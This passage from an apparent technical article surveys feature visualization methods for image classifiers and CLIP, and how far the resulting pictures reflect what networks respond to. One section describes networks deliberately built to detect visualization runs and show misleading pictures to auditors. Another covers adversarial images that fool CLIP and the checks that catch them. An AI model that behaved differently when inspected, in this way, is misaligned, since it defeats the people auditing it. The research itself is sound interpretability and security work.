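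Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. The update becomes x ← r(x) + η∇s(x), where r is the blur. A blur multiplies each wave pattern in the image, called a Fourier component, by a factor b that is close to 1 for coarse waves and smaller for fine ones. If the gradient for a component stays at g, the component settles at

ηg / (1 − b)

With b = 0.99 this is 100ηg, and with b = 0.5 it is 2ηg. So blurring reduces fine patterns, but a large enough gradient can still produce them. Blurring also softens real edges, because a sharp edge needs fine components. Mike Tyka instead used a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but mostly preserves edges. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a slight improvement.

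These penalties constrain local texture but not the overall arrangement. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues show "bell pepper" images with pieces of pepper scattered across the picture instead of one whole pepper. Perhaps the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper, because shiny green skin was enough to classify the photographs. But the search could also be responsible, since adding another patch of skin raises the score more easily than rearranging the whole picture. Researchers have tried to get more coherent pictures by favouring changes near the centre or by starting from the average of several training photographs. This helped somewhat but added more settings to tune.

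### Random transformations

When the program randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, it maximizes the average score over many slightly different versions of it. *Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail.

When the score is averaged over small shifts of the image, the optimizer gains almost nothing by adding fine patterns but still gains a good deal from broad ones. Suppose a linear scorer's weights form a wave across the image, and the image contains the matching wave. Shifting the image sideways by d pixels multiplies the score by cos(2πd/P), where P is the wave's period in pixels. If P is 2, as in a checkerboard, every odd shift reverses the score's sign, and the average over all whole-pixel shifts from −16 to 16 is only 3% of the original score. If P is 64, the average is 62%.

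Fel, Boissin and colleagues report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that the standard method fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations are added.

### Learned priors

Hand-written penalties are rough substitutes for a model of which images are likely. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues makes this precise by splitting the joint probability of an image x and a class y:

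log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The classifier supplies the first term on the right. Plain gradient ascent leaves out the second.

One way to include it is to search the latent codes of a generator. Nguyen and colleagues trained a GAN-type generator to turn 4,096 activations from CaffeNet back into the photographs that produced them. They then adjusted these numbers until the generated image strongly activated the chosen unit. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so the search produces coherent objects instead of independent dots. The pictures had more natural colours and better overall structure than those from six earlier methods. However, the pictures for a given unit were not very varied, and they resembled the nine real photographs that activated it most.

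Their later method used a denoising autoencoder. The correction that such a network makes to an input points towards more probable inputs, which gives an estimate of ∇log p. In terms of the image, each update has three parts:

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(y | x) + ε₂∇log p(x) + noise

The ε₁ term raises the class probability, the ε₂ term makes the image more typical, and the noise adds variety. In practice, the learned prior acts on the generator's code instead of the pixels.

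Learned priors give the most photorealistic results of any method that makes new images, but the prior, like any generator, may shape a picture more than the scorer does.

### Preconditioning in a Fourier basis

Some early work blurred the gradient instead of the image. This amounts to running the same search in different coordinates, which is called preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* argues that it differs from a penalty because fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps adding them.

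The coordinates that Olah and colleagues recommend are scaled Fourier components. In natural images, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. The program therefore stores the image as a list of numbers z, one complex number for each wave, and computes the pixels from it:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves, and w multiplies each number in z by one over its wave's frequency. A gradient step on z changes each wave by ηw² times that wave's gradient. If a wave with 2 cycles across the image and one with 100 cycles have equal gradients, the first changes 2,500 times as much. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes every number in z by about the same amount, which reduces the ratio to about 50. The program applies a similar correction to the colour channels, because red, green and blue values also tend to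 rise and fall together.

Searching over z instead of pixels changes the path, and with it the peak that the search reaches from a given start. Broad shapes form early, before fine patterns have had time to grow, and the search tends to end at a peak near those shapes. Every image corresponds to exactly one z, so the same images still score highest, and every peak in terms of pixels, including the adversarial ones, is still a peak in terms of z.

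The opposite choice of coordinates makes the noise worse. If the program measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, as in the Fast Gradient Sign Method. *Feature Visualization* shows that this direction has more fine detail than the ordinary gradient.

Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether preconditioning leads to different local maxima or only reaches the same ones faster. Their runs kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the optimization had not converged. But with all other constraints turned off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

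### A procedure to code

The following recipe combines preconditioning with random transformations. Most of the settings come from *Feature Visualization*, and the starting values are the defaults in Lucent, a PyTorch library.

1. Load a trained classifier such as GoogLeNet, freeze its weights, and choose a channel or a class logit as the score.
2. Draw a random complex number for every spatial frequency in each of three colour channels, with a standard deviation of 0.01. These are the numbers to optimize.
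3. Divide each number by its frequency in cycles per pixel, using one over the image width in place of frequency zero. Apply the inverse Fourier transform.
4. Multiply the three channels at each pixel by a fixed 3 × 3 matrix that restores the usual correlations between colours. Apply a sigmoid function to bring all values between 0 and 1.
5. Pad the image by 16 pixels and shift it by up to 16. Rescale it by a random choice of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, and rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels, then crop the padding.
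6. Normalize the pixel values as the classifier expects, compute the score, and backpropagate to the numbers from step 2.
7. Update those numbers with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Repeat steps 3 to 7, with new random transformations each time, for 2,560 updates in total.

Running the same code with plain pixels and without step 5 is a useful comparison, because it should bring back the noise.

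### Fixing the strength of every frequency

The recipe works on GoogLeNet but much less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for every ImageNet class with a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. The team didn't see this with older networks such as VGG. We would expect this excess if preconditioning only delays the fine patterns.

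Their method, MACO, removes the choice. Each Fourier component has a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ s(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ]

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over transformations. Fel and colleagues chose the phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people rely on them more than on magnitudes to recognize objects. To adapt the recipe above, start with random phases and replace the transformations in step 5 with two others: noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, and a random crop covering about 25% of the image on average. The team ran 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0. Horama, a PyTorch library, includes the official version.

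The comparison used 500 images per method on three networks. The two measures were FID and the distance, in the network's internal representation, between each image and the nearest photographs of its class. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Network | MACO | Fourier recipe | Plain pixels with transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class photographs | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
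| | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| | ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |

The FID gains are small, but the difference was larger when Fel and colleagues tested the images on six classifiers that had not been used to make them. For images made with ResNetV2, these classifiers assigned 82–97% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20–64% of those made with the Fourier recipe.

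In a test with 174 people, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to pick the copy that would activate a unit more. Some first saw images made for that unit. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images from the Fourier recipe, who did no better than people who saw no images made for the unit.

The ablation, which removed parts of the method one by one, makes the role of the fixed magnitudes less clear. On FlexiViT, removing both the crops and the noise raised the logit from 5.05 to 11.7 and worsened the FID from 208 to 325. So even images with natural magnitudes can score higher while looking less natural. Without any transformations, the Fourier recipe had a slightly better FID than MACO, at 313, but a slightly worse distance to class photographs. Much of MACO's advantage may therefore come from its unusually tight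 crops. The main comparison can't show whether this is true, because the Fourier recipe used different transformations there.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer work often optimizes for something other than the highest possible activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real photographs of a class, or photograph patches that strongly activate a unit, and records how their activations are distributed in several layers. It then optimizes an image so that its activations have a similar distribution. To compare the two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and penalizes differences between values of the same rank. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere is penalized because it has too many high activations.

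Görgün and colleagues used CLIP as a held-out classifier. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP assigned to the intended class out of 1,000 classes. DeepInversion is an older method that maximizes the class logit while matching feature statistics, and they ran it on only two of the networks.

| Target network | Real photographs | Fourier recipe | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
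| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 |

DenseNet121 gave the intended label to every DeepInversion image, but CLIP did so for only 10%. Most of those images therefore contain adversarial patterns, despite the matched statistics. In a study with 58 people, VITAL also got the best ratings, and participants' descriptions of its images were closest to the true class names.

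In the VITAL tests, ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 29% of the MACO images made for it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests by Fel and colleagues, in which unrelated classifiers recognized most MACO images. The networks and image sizes differed (224 pixels in one case and 512 in the other), which suggests that MACO is sensitive to its settings. VITAL also has an advantage over MACO because it works from real photographs of the target class, which puts it much closer to the dataset end of the range.

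Other groups use diffusion models as priors. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, until the resulting picture activates chosen units of a frozen classifier. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) also uses Stable Diffusion, steering it with CLIP vectors to make images that strongly activate artificial and biological networks.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to searching through prompts, because a network may respond to visual details that no prompt describes. They also object to maximization itself, even with a good penalty. The single most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. If 150,528 pixel values varied independently around mid-grey, for example, the most probable image would be flat grey, and a random draw would practically never look like that. Zhou and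 colleagues therefore draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images, as a diffusion model represents it, and β sets how strongly the score counts. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image and nudges the current one in the direction that raises the score of that estimate.

Zhou and colleagues tested the sampling method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network. The features came from a type of sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampling method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a prompt-based method, at similar levels of activation. Two AI models also scored it highest. However, the human panel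 was very small, and the method is slower and needs more memory than direct optimization. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

No method has become standard. To visualize sparse autoencoder features, *SALVE* (2025) still uses random transformations, total variation and a penalty on large pixel values. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO for one of its steps. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, optimized images against a model that predicts activity in the human visual cortex, then showed them to people in a brain scanner to check the predictions.

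The noise returns when researchers apply these methods to a new kind of network. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized units inside Stable Diffusion, using many of the techniques from 2015 to 2017. When they didn't start from an existing image, every unit they tried produced high-frequency noise. Even with a starting image, the result for one ordinary channel was a jumble of eyes, paws and fur, although its activation reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use. A sparse autoencoder feature gave a much clearer result, with diagonal strokes across the picture that matched the layout of the dataset images that activated it. Its activation reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4.

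## Do the cleaned-up pictures show what the network responds to?

The cleaned-up pictures only partly show what the network responds to. They help people predict what will activate a unit, but ordinary photographs help at least as much, and a clear picture can be misleading.

One reason is that whatever makes a picture readable also affects its content. Zhou and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Suppose the program maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty such as total variation. The result is the most probable image under the distribution

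π(x) ∝ exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The first factor comes from the network and the second from the researcher. A picture may be smooth because the unit responds to smooth surfaces, or because the penalty removed the texture that the unit responds to.

A generator adds far more to a picture than a penalty does. Every picture from *DEXTER*, for instance, has Stable Diffusion's lighting and backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model with both a DINOv3 feature and a CLIP score for a fixed text. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content changed a great deal as the match with the text increased. This suggests that a high activation leaves much of a picture's content open, so something other than the feature has to determine the rest.

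Researchers also choose methods and settings by eye. For one figure in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped three optimization runs after 512 steps and three others after 6 or 32, because those pictures looked best. They note that there is no principled way to choose, and that longer runs gave similar but oversaturated pictures. This is probably harmless in a single figure, but if a network depends on patterns that look like noise to people, researchers across the field who keep the most readable pictures will discard the accurate ones.

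### The case for optimization

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. A photograph shows everything in front of the camera, whereas optimization from noise selects only for what raises the score. This argument is strongest when the constraints are weak, but the pictures are then hardest to read.

Researchers can also test their interpretation of a picture by optimizing several images for the same unit together, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Olah and colleagues did this for a GoogLeNet unit that seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its picture had eyes and downward-curving edges. The varied pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit, including one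 of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur, supported this conclusion.

That is a good check, because the photographs could have contradicted the new interpretation. But the term that rewards differences can add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Some units also respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could represent it.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

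Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the pictures help people predict which images activate a channel strongly. In the main experiment, ten participants saw reference images that activated a GoogLeNet channel, some strongly and some weakly, and then had to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either made with the Fourier recipe or photographs from ImageNet, and a control condition had none.

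Participants who saw photographs did clearly better and answered correct trials about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Choosing units with especially readable pictures didn't help significantly either.

But this task may favour photographs, because a participant can choose correctly by looking for something that often appears with the cause, such as the branch under a bird. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim about causes more directly, using a task that Fel and colleagues later used to test MACO. Participants chose between two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each partly covered by a 90 × 90 pixel square. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and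 least in the other. If optimized pictures isolate causes, they should have an advantage in this task.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimized pictures | 82% | 67–68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks. The covering test had 50 online participants for each type of reference image. Mixing photographs with optimized pictures, or blurring everything in a photograph except the most important patch, gave about the same accuracy as the other references. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast, without using any references, gave 63% accuracy.

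Optimized pictures carry information about what causes a unit to respond, but in this test they were no more informative than photographs. A square that covers a dog's eye may also cover much of its face, so the result is weaker evidence about units that respond to small details. Both studies tested only the 2017 recipe on GoogLeNet.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants choosing between two photographs can do better than guessing even when the strongly activating references are replaced with ones that reveal little or nothing about the unit. The replacements came from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could apparently rule out one photograph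 because it resembled the weakly activating references.

Accuracy in the task therefore overstates how well people understand the unit, and correcting for this can change how networks compare. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the task to compare networks and found that units did not become easier to interpret with larger models, more data, different architectures or different training. It reported 83% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

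Photographs probably still have an advantage over optimized pictures despite this criticism. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, so participants couldn't use the same shortcut. Accuracy was 65% with an optimized picture and 73% with a photograph.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Because everyone saw all three, the study can't isolate what the MACO pictures contributed. But it does give a reason to distrust readability as a standard, because of six networks, people were most confident about the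 features of DINOv2, which ranked last both for locating features and for agreement between people's descriptions.

### Networks altered to show misleading pictures

Geirhos and colleagues used two methods to build networks that behaved normally on photographs while their visualizations showed something unrelated.

One uses a small circuit. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The researchers add a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization run, and three more units:

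B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and the new unit A responds to feathers. During a visualization run, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient then comes only from the donut unit, and the optimizer produces an image of a donut.

The detector can easily tell optimized images from photographs, because the runs start from noise and never produce anything like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time on images it had not seen in training. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to swap the visualizations of all the class units in GoogLeNet, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa by storing the image in the weights of an added filter.

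Their other method, which needs no detector, adds computations to a layer of ResNet-50 that output zero for photographs and switch on only at activations higher than photographs produce. Visualization runs reach those higher activations, so all 512 units in the layer gave nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy didn't change. A slightly adjusted version also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

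These networks show that a network's behaviour on photographs doesn't determine what optimization will produce. This is a problem for an auditor who uses visualizations to inspect somebody else's model. Because the networks were deliberately constructed, they don't show that the pictures from ordinary networks are wrong. But the second method is relevant to ordinary networks too, because optimization often pushes their activations beyond the range that photographs produce.

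### Do ordinary networks process the pictures like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used the Fourier recipe to make ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from a visualization and those from photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes.

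Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, and a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Unusual content alone doesn't seem to explain the low similarity, because photographs of objects outside the ImageNet categories were still processed more similarly to one another than visualizations were to photographs.

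Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. That seems right for the layers leading up to the final unit, at least in GoogLeNet with this recipe, but the pictures may still show what the final unit responds to. A line drawing of a cat, for example, may activate early layers very differently from a photograph and still correctly show that the unit responds to pointed ears. The researchers accept differences in low-level features, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, which are supposed to represent parts of objects.

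Passing the check wouldn't prove a picture accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this mistake by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, so that a unit for birds' beaks doesn't get a picture full of grass. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are.

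### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from visualizations alone. They assume that optimization works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations. They then ask whether an observer who has those images and their activation values can predict the activation for any other image.

Suppose, for example, that a function of one variable has its minimum, 0, at x = 0.2 and its maximum, 1, at x = 0.8. It could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 1, or it could rise from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stay there. Both functions fit the same visualization, but at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1. Any prediction at that point must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, so its worst-case error is no better than that of always guessing the midpoint, 0.5.

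The proof extends this to neural networks, including those trained to minimize average error. For nearly every function and any way of reading the visualizations, another function has the same visualizations but leaves the observer doing no better at some input than guessing the midpoint. Knowing that the function always increases, or that it consists of linear pieces, doesn't help. Knowing that it is convex (bowl-shaped) lowers the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. If the observer knows a sufficiently low limit on how fast the function can change, they may be able to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Of the function types studied, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input always allow exact prediction.

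This worst-case result doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, because real networks may tend to behave in ways that match people's guesses. But the visualization doesn't show whether a particular unit behaves that way. Some early evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people tended to do better on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimization (the rank correlation between the angle and people's scores was −0.36).

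The theory also weakens the defence that researchers can check the pictures against photographs. The most strongly activating photographs are only a few points on the same function, so they don't determine the rest of it either. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using both, and treating visualizations as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods.

### The noise still gets a high score

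All the methods for cleaning up the pictures change which images the search reaches, but none of them changes the scorer's weights. If a researcher saves the static from an unconstrained search for "bell pepper" and then uses MACO to make a picture of a pepper, the same classifier will still give the static the score it gave before.

Even recognizable optimized pictures may be far outside the normal range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized an image against a frozen model of brain activity, raising the predicted response of a face-selective brain area to about four times the level for a portrait photograph. That comparison used only one photograph, but the paper describes the effect as familiar in feature visualization. Hiding the adversarial pattern doesn't change how the scorer responds to it, and a search without the same constraints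 can find it again.

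## What happens when the target is a CLIP score?

Optimizing an image for a high CLIP score also produces noise if nothing constrains the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) show this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* with four runs for the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". Optimizing raw pixels gave an image that looks like pure noise. When they added random noise to the pixels before each scoring, faint structure appeared, and when they added random shifts as well, the shapes of Cambridge buildings appeared. In the last run, they also built the image as a sum of pictures at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, which produced a readable scene.

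The text stayed the same, so the differences between the pictures came from the constraints. But this is a single example, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan added the constraints in only one order, so the pictures don't show what each constraint would do alone.

### Nearly blank images that outscore photographs

A search on raw pixels can exploit CLIP without gradients. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) start with a white canvas. Their program, SPOOK, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, replaces it with a random number, and keeps the change only if the CLIP score rises. After 50,000 attempts per text, it had changed an average of 0.29% of the values (about 440 of 150,528), and the result still looked to a person like a white canvas with a few specks.

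The team made one canvas for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using texts of the form "a photo of a …". The specked canvases had an average CLIP score of 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the same categories and 0.176 for the blank canvas. Of the specked canvases, 94.1% scored higher with their own text than with any of the other 999.

A score of 0.267 means that the vectors of a photograph and its text are about 74° apart. The blank canvas is about 80° from the text, and the specked one about 71°. CLIP's training only required matching pairs to score higher than mismatched ones, so it never had to bring a photograph's vector close to its text's vector. An optimizer therefore has a lot of room to raise an image's score above those of photographs, and the training data contain few examples of images that score this high.

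When Nguyen and colleagues tried to make fooling images for ImageNet by randomly mutating pixels, starting from random noise, they mostly failed. The starting image seems to matter a lot, because SPOOK also nearly stopped working when Gupta and colleagues replaced the white canvas with dense noise.

The specks aren't a faint sketch of the object either. When the team gradually blended a specked canvas into a real photograph of the same category, the score often dropped sharply before it recovered. Cropping, blurring, compressing or resizing the canvas can destroy the effect, and the specks work poorly on other CLIP models. But neither problem affects an attacker who can submit an unaltered file to a known model. When the team added its 1,000 canvases to 1.28 million photographs, CLIP ranked the matching canvas above every photograph for 32.1% of the category texts.

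A penalty on fine detail doesn't rule out such patterns. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes a search that moved images a long way in CLIP's vector space despite a total variation penalty, even though the images looked almost unchanged to a person. The experiment covered only a small set of images.

### Big Sleep and VQGAN-CLIP

The programs that made CLIP popular for generating pictures in 2021 optimized a generator's latent code instead of pixels. Big Sleep, an open-source program, uses BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. BigGAN's code consists of random numbers z, which vary the picture, and a vector y, which specifies the category. The optimizer can change both, so it can reach mixtures of categories that BigGAN never saw in training. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) found Big Sleep's pictures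 visually interesting but often unclear. For instance, the program couldn't produce a recognizable blue dog.

Crowson and colleagues made VQGAN-CLIP public in April 2021. Ryan Murdock developed a very similar combination at the same time but didn't release it. VQGAN represents an image as a grid of vectors from a learned list, and the program optimizes this grid. The CLIP loss is based on the squared angle between the text's vector and that of each randomly altered copy of the image, so it falls as the CLIP score rises. With the penalty on large latent values, the full objective to minimize is

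L = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ²

where the zᵢ are the N values in the latent code and α sets the strength of the penalty. To edit a photograph, the user starts from its code instead of a random one.

Crowson and colleagues used many copies because the gradient from a single image is very noisy. They also compared example pictures made with different augmentations, but took no measurements. In these examples, affine distortions, such as small rotations and shifts, reduced clutter and repeated objects. Changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and noise helped separate the foreground from the background.

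They did have people rate, from 1 to 5, how well the finished method's pictures matched 12 texts, and VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. Three versions of trained text-to-image generators averaged 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3, even though the team picked the best of five pictures for each of them and gave VQGAN-CLIP only one attempt. This is good evidence that a constrained search against CLIP can produce what a text describes. However, the team also chose the texts, and many asked for paintings or drawings, in which odd textures do less harm than in a photograph. The team had no access to the full versions of OpenAI's generators, DALL-E and GLIDE, so it used publicly available models for the comparison.

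### A dog that scores as a cat

Restricting the search to a GAN's images doesn't by itself prevent adversarial patterns. In one test, Liu and colleagues started from a BigGAN code that produced a dog and optimized it for the text "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, with slightly different colours.

The GAN kept the picture realistic, so it had none of the noise of raw-pixel searches. But a GAN can produce many slightly different dogs, and some of them happen to have CLIP vectors closer to the vector of the text about a cat. The optimizer found one of these dogs before it found a cat. The same CLIP model did lead to a cat once Liu and colleagues changed the objective, so the earlier result doesn't show that CLIP can't tell the two animals apart, though the final image and its score alone might suggest it.

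Even the realism depends on where the search starts. BigGAN learned to generate images from 1,000 category vectors. When Liu and colleagues started the category input y at random numbers instead of these vectors, the images were still noise after optimization. So the generator's latent space contains codes that don't correspond to natural images, and an optimizer can end up at one of them.

### Averaging the score over augmentations

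The new objective, called AugCLIP, is the average CLIP score of randomly altered copies of the image:

s_Aug(T, I) = E[ s(T, I′) ], with I′ drawn from π(· | I)

Here T is the text, I is the image, s is the ordinary CLIP score, and π is the distribution of altered copies. To make the copies, Liu and colleagues changed the colours, shifted and resized the image, and blanked out random parts of it. With the score based on these copies, the search that had left the dog in place quickly turned it into a white cat.

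An invented example shows why the average is harder to exploit. Suppose a subtle pattern raises the score by 0.10 but survives in only one of every 50 altered copies, so it raises the average by 0.002. Turning the dog into a cat raises the score by only 0.06, but in nearly every copy, because the cat is still recognisable after a small shift or a change of colour. The cat therefore raises the average about 30 times as much as the pattern does, even though the pattern raises the plain score more.

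The argument assumes that CLIP handles altered images well. Liu and colleagues think this is reasonable because CLIP's training images vary in colour, position and viewpoint. They also point out that averaging smooths the score, so it has fewer sharp local peaks.

Maximizing AugCLIP raised the plain CLIP score about as much as maximizing CLIP directly did, but maximizing CLIP raised AugCLIP only a little. This makes sense if the unaltered image is much like any other copy. If the average over the copies rises by 0.06, a typical copy has risen by about that much, whereas a single copy can rise a lot with little effect on the average. Someone who suspects an adversarial pattern can therefore score some altered copies and see whether the gain persists.

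*FoCLIP* (2025) uses a similar check. Its optimized images lost an average of 63.2% of their CLIP score when converted to grey, while the originals lost 8.5%. A detector based on this difference was up to 91% accurate. But an attacker who knows about the check can include grey copies in the average, so that the search favors patterns that survive the conversion. Averaging removes only the exploits that the chosen augmentations destroy.

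### Checking the pictures with a second model

FuseDream, the full method, also searches more carefully. It generates 10,000 random codes, keeps the k with the highest AugCLIP scores, and optimizes both these codes and the weights for combining them. An optional step composes two pictures into one scene.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written descriptions. For each generated picture, a model had to pick the right caption from a list that included 99 random ones. They ran this test once with CLIP and once with a separate retrieval model, which FuseDream had not optimized against. The comparison also included DM-GAN, a generator trained with that retrieval model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and the FID. The FuseDream row is for k = 10 with images 256 pixels wide.

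| Images | Correct according to CLIP | Correct according to the separate model | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.84 | 68.58 | 6.09 |
| Big Sleep | 91.89 | 28.75 | 66.46 |
| FuseDream | 98.46 | 66.06 | 21.89 |
| DM-GAN | 65.45 | 91.87 | 27.34 |

Big Sleep's pictures score higher than real photographs on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its caption, but 40 percentage points lower than the photographs on the separate model. Much of Big Sleep's CLIP score therefore seems to come from patterns that only CLIP responds to. An unfamiliar drawing style could also lower the separate model's scores, but this can't be the whole explanation, since FuseDream uses the same type of generator and scores more than twice as high on that model.

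FuseDream's 66.06% on the separate model is only slightly below the figure for photographs, so most of its improvement looks real. But CLIP scores it almost 16 points above the photographs. Some of that gap may be harmless, because a photograph usually contains things its caption leaves out, and a picture made from the caption can be easier to match without them. The rest may come from adversarial patterns that survive the augmentations. We can't separate these possibilities from this comparison, or determine how much of the gain over Big Sleep comes from AugCLIP and how much from the better search.

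The separate model has serious weaknesses as a measure of how well images match their captions. It picked the wrong caption for nearly a third of real photographs, so a difference of two or three points from the photographs means little. The 99 other captions were random, so the model will usually pick the right caption for a picture with roughly the right objects, even if their number, colour or arrangement is wrong. The comparison also has no human ratings.

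The separate retrieval model matched DM-GAN's pictures far more accurately than real photographs, while CLIP matched them less accurately than real photographs. Big Sleep showed the reverse pattern. The retrieval model is therefore a useful check on FuseDream only because nobody had optimized FuseDream's pictures for it. It would stop being a useful check if the field adopted it as the standard measure and tuned generators to it.

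### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, went back to searching without a generator and kept the sum of resolutions from the Cambridge pictures. They compute the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

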